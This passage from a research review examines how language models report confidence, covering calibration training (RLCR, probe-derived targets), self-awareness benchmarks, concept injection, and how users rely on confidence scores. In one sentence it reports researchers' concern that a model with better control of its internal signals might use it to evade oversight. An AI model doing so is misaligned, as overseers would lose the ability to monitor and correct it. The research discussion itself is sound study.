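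Training on ratings improved discrimination in all three domains but made calibration worse on common misconceptions. Training on comparisons did not improve the ratings, and training on ratings did not reliably improve the comparisons. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two distinct routines rather than two ways of expressing one uncertainty signal. But both routines may draw on one signal, with the model having to learn separately how to express it in each format. Training on both tasks improved GPT-4.1-mini's performance on both but made Llama worse at comparisons, so neither explanation fully fits the results.

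In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues used the raw agreement among the samples as the training target, without converting it into accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC was about the same, but its ECE was 0.27 higher on average. The model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones therefore came from learning to report its consistency. Its low ECE with the converted target came from an adjustment that the researchers had calculated from an answer key. This adjustment is much like a fitted temperature, except that the training put it into the model's weights.

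Cacioli tried something similar with Gemma 3 4B and preregistered his plan. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained the model to state a confidence between 5% and 95%, depending on how many of the ten were right. To avoid teaching false answers, he kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was correct. This removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, and the model learned to state a high number every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the plan required him to stop.

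He then ran an unregistered version with all 2,000 questions, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. When he shuffled the target percentages among the questions, the AUROC was 0.501, so practice with the format does not explain the improvement. The trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% confidence and 77% at 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Its accuracy on trivia also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the training changed the answers as well as the confidence ratings.

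Cacioli's method trained the model to state confidence based on how many of its sampled answers matched an answer key, so it taught the model about its past accuracy. He describes this as distilling self-consistency into verbal confidence, but a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, and his method would train it to state 5% confidence. He says the result does not show a change in the model's underlying metacognitive capacity.

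Xi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B using confidence scores derived from its own activations. They first trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the answer, to predict whether the answer was right. They then had the model answer other questions, replaced its stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned it on the results. For example, Qwen said with 85% confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 66%, so the training example kept "York" and changed the confidence to 66%. Fine-tuning reduced the ECE on unfamiliar sets of factual questions from 0.542 to 0.113.

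The probe mainly detected which questions the model could answer. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe separated them with an AUROC of only 0.65, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. Also, Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B, while the probe had read the activations of the version trained to reason. So a network can learn to state these scores from text that a closely related network wrote.

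A researcher could test whether training improves a model's evaluation of its answers or only its report of that evaluation by fitting the same kind of probe before and after training. If the probe does equally well both times while the stated confidence improves, the training has probably changed only the report. This is the most natural reading of the work by Xi and colleagues, since the probe's scores existed before the fine-tuning.

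RLCR may have done more than teach the model to report information it already had. A linear probe on the model rewarded only for correctness had an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA and 0.53 elsewhere, well below the AUROC of the RLCR model's stated confidence. But the probe read only the last layer, and Xi and colleagues found the best signals in the middle layers of their models, so the probe may have missed information that was already in the model.

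### What a reader takes from the number

Even well-calibrated confidence is useful only if people interpret it correctly. Steyvers and Peters report that people rely heavily on expressions of uncertainty, but language models tend not to produce them. Training on human preferences may be part of the cause, since people comparing responses tend to prefer those without hedging. Readers may take the absence of "I'm not sure" as a sign of confidence, and trust the answer more than even the model's own overconfident rating would justify. Readers who know little about the subject are likely to be especially vulnerable, because they are worse at judging others' expertise and may go by superficial features such as the length of an answer.

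Precise numbers could mislead in a similar way. Steyvers and colleagues added small random amounts to the percentages in their training examples. On trivia, GPT-4.1-mini then used 81 different confidence values, compared with 12 without the noise, but its calibration and discrimination were about the same. The extra precision came from random noise, though a reader might take 73% rather than 75% as a sign that the model had considered the question more carefully.

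Liu and colleagues cite evidence that more discriminating and more faithful confidence improves users' perception of a model's accuracy. This helps only if users get better at telling which answers are right. If they just trust every answer more, they will also accept more wrong ones. A study can distinguish these outcomes by asking users how likely each answer is to be correct and computing the AUROC of their judgments. Comparing this with the AUROC of the model's own probabilities would show how much information is lost between the model and the user.

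One training method rewards a model for conveying its uncertainty accurately to a listener. According to Steyvers and Peters, this improves discrimination. But it can also teach the model to hedge in ways that only the listener used in training understands, so researchers need to test whether the method works with people.

### Other reports about itself

Accurate confidence gives little reason to trust a model's other reports about itself, such as why it gave an answer, what it prefers or what is happening in its activations. Accurate confidence is unusually easy to train and check because an answer key shows whether each answer was right. RLCR's reward cannot be calculated without one. Checking a report about an internal state requires an independent way to find out what the state was.

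The results on transfer make it look even less justified to trust a model's explanations of its decisions on the grounds that its confidence ratings are accurate. GPT-4.1-mini learned to rate its confidence in single answers without getting reliably better at choosing which of two questions it could answer. Both tasks concern the model's own accuracy, and they are much more alike than a confidence rating and an explanation of a decision.

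Researchers have also found that models can accurately report some things other than their confidence. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Cash and Oppenheimer in which models stated how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision. GPT-5 could do this about as well as people, while GPT-4o could not. Researchers can test such reports by changing one factor at a time and seeing how the decision shifts. An accurate report could still come from general knowledge of how such decisions are usually made, so it would help to use decisions in which the model weighs the factors in an unusual way.

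Concept injection is a more direct test of a model's reports about its activations. Researchers steer the model toward a concept, such as the ocean, and ask whether it detects anything. Liu and colleagues conclude that models can sometimes identify injected concepts but that the ability is fragile. Success can also be hard to interpret, because steering makes the model more likely to write "ocean" whether or not it detects anything. The evidence would be better if the model reported something unusual before writing any word related to the concept, and rarely reported anything unusual when nothing had been injected.

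A model may also be able to report only some of its internal states. In neurofeedback experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, the directions that models could report or control spanned a much smaller space than their activations. A model's success at reporting or controlling one direction is therefore weak evidence that it can do the same with others. Liu and colleagues also worry that a model with better control of its internal signals might use that control to evade oversight.

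In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, the newest from 2025, on 15 abilities grouped into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. They argue for measuring the groups separately because scores varied more within each group (standard deviations of 6.8 to 9.6 points) than the overall average did (6.5). But averages normally vary less than their parts. If the four groups were unrelated and each had a standard deviation of about 8, the standard deviation of their average would be about 4. A figure of 6.5 implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between groups, so a model that does well in one tends to do well in the others. This could reflect general ability, since social and situational awareness concern other people and the model's situation rather than the model itself.

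Some of the tests also cannot show whether a self-report is true. In one, a model is asked for its favorite ice cream flavor ten times and scores higher the more consistent its answers are. Seven answers of "vanilla" and three of "chocolate" score 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and ten answers of "vanilla" score 1. A program that always printed "vanilla" would also score 1. In another, a model is asked whether it knows how to solve a problem that it has just attempted. A model that gets 5% of the problems right and always answers "no" would score 95%, even though its reports carry no information about which problems it solved.

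### Relying on a score without knowing what it represents

A user may not care whether a confidence score involves self-knowledge, as long as it predicts errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) contains a derivation that makes this argument precise. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its confidence c is at least t. A careful user sets t high and a relaxed one sets it low. Accepting a right answer gains 1 − t, accepting a wrong one loses t, and rejecting an answer gains nothing. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the gain is

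∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2

Twice the benefit to users is 2cy − c², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This equals the RLCR reward, y − (c − y)², because y² = y. For a right answer with 80% confidence, both formulas give 0.96. The benefit depends only on the stated confidence and whether the answer is right, so a table of question difficulty would be as useful as a flawless self-monitor if it produced the same numbers.

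In experiments by Nelson and colleagues, other people's recall rates predicted a person's performance better than that person's own feeling of knowing, so a teacher could reasonably prefer those rates for predicting which questions a student would miss. Poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful if someone has measured how far off it is. After Cacioli's second training run, a user who knew that answers given with 95% confidence were right 77% of the time could still decide sensibly which trivia answers to check.

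The argument depends on the test questions resembling the ones the user will ask. Suppose a model states 90% confidence for a large group of answers, but is right 95% of the time on common topics and 50% of the time on rare ones. If the test contains eight common questions for every rare one, 90% of the answers are right and the stated confidence appears perfectly calibrated. A user who asks about both kinds equally often gets right answers only 72.5% of the time. The output doesn't show this drop, because the model still states 90% for every answer.

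These failures can be large in trained models. The RLCR model's ECE was seven times as high on other sets of questions as on HotpotQA. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on ratings nearly doubled its ECE on common misconceptions. The probe that Xi and colleagues trained on trivia could still rank answers to mathematics problems, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. Yax and colleagues also found that scores that track a model's past accuracy tend to match its accuracy less well on unfamiliar topics.

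A score that responded to the model's own processing might do better. If the model retrieves facts about rare topics less reliably and the score reflects this, questions about those topics would get lower confidence even if the test contained few of them. But access to internal states doesn't guarantee that a score will stay calibrated. The probe on Qwen3-14B read activations directly and still lost its calibration on mathematics. Even a simple estimate of difficulty might work well across many subjects if the same kinds of question are hard in all of them.

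Changing the model while keeping the questions the same should show most clearly whether its confidence reflects what it knows or only how hard the questions look. For example, a developer might compress a model to make it cheaper to run and damage its knowledge of medicine. A score based only on how hard the questions look would not fall. A researcher could test for this by deliberately degrading a model and checking whether its stated confidence drops on the questions it can no longer answer. When Webb and colleagues added noise to an image classifier, it became less accurate but more confident.

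Until such tests are routine, a user can check a sample of answers from her own work. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, the share of right answers in a random sample of 100 such answers will usually fall within about 6 points of that figure, so finding only 70 right would be strong evidence of a problem. Finding seven right in a sample of ten would prove little. If she has to verify 100 answers each time her subject changes or the developer updates the model, the confidence score may save her less work than she had hoped.
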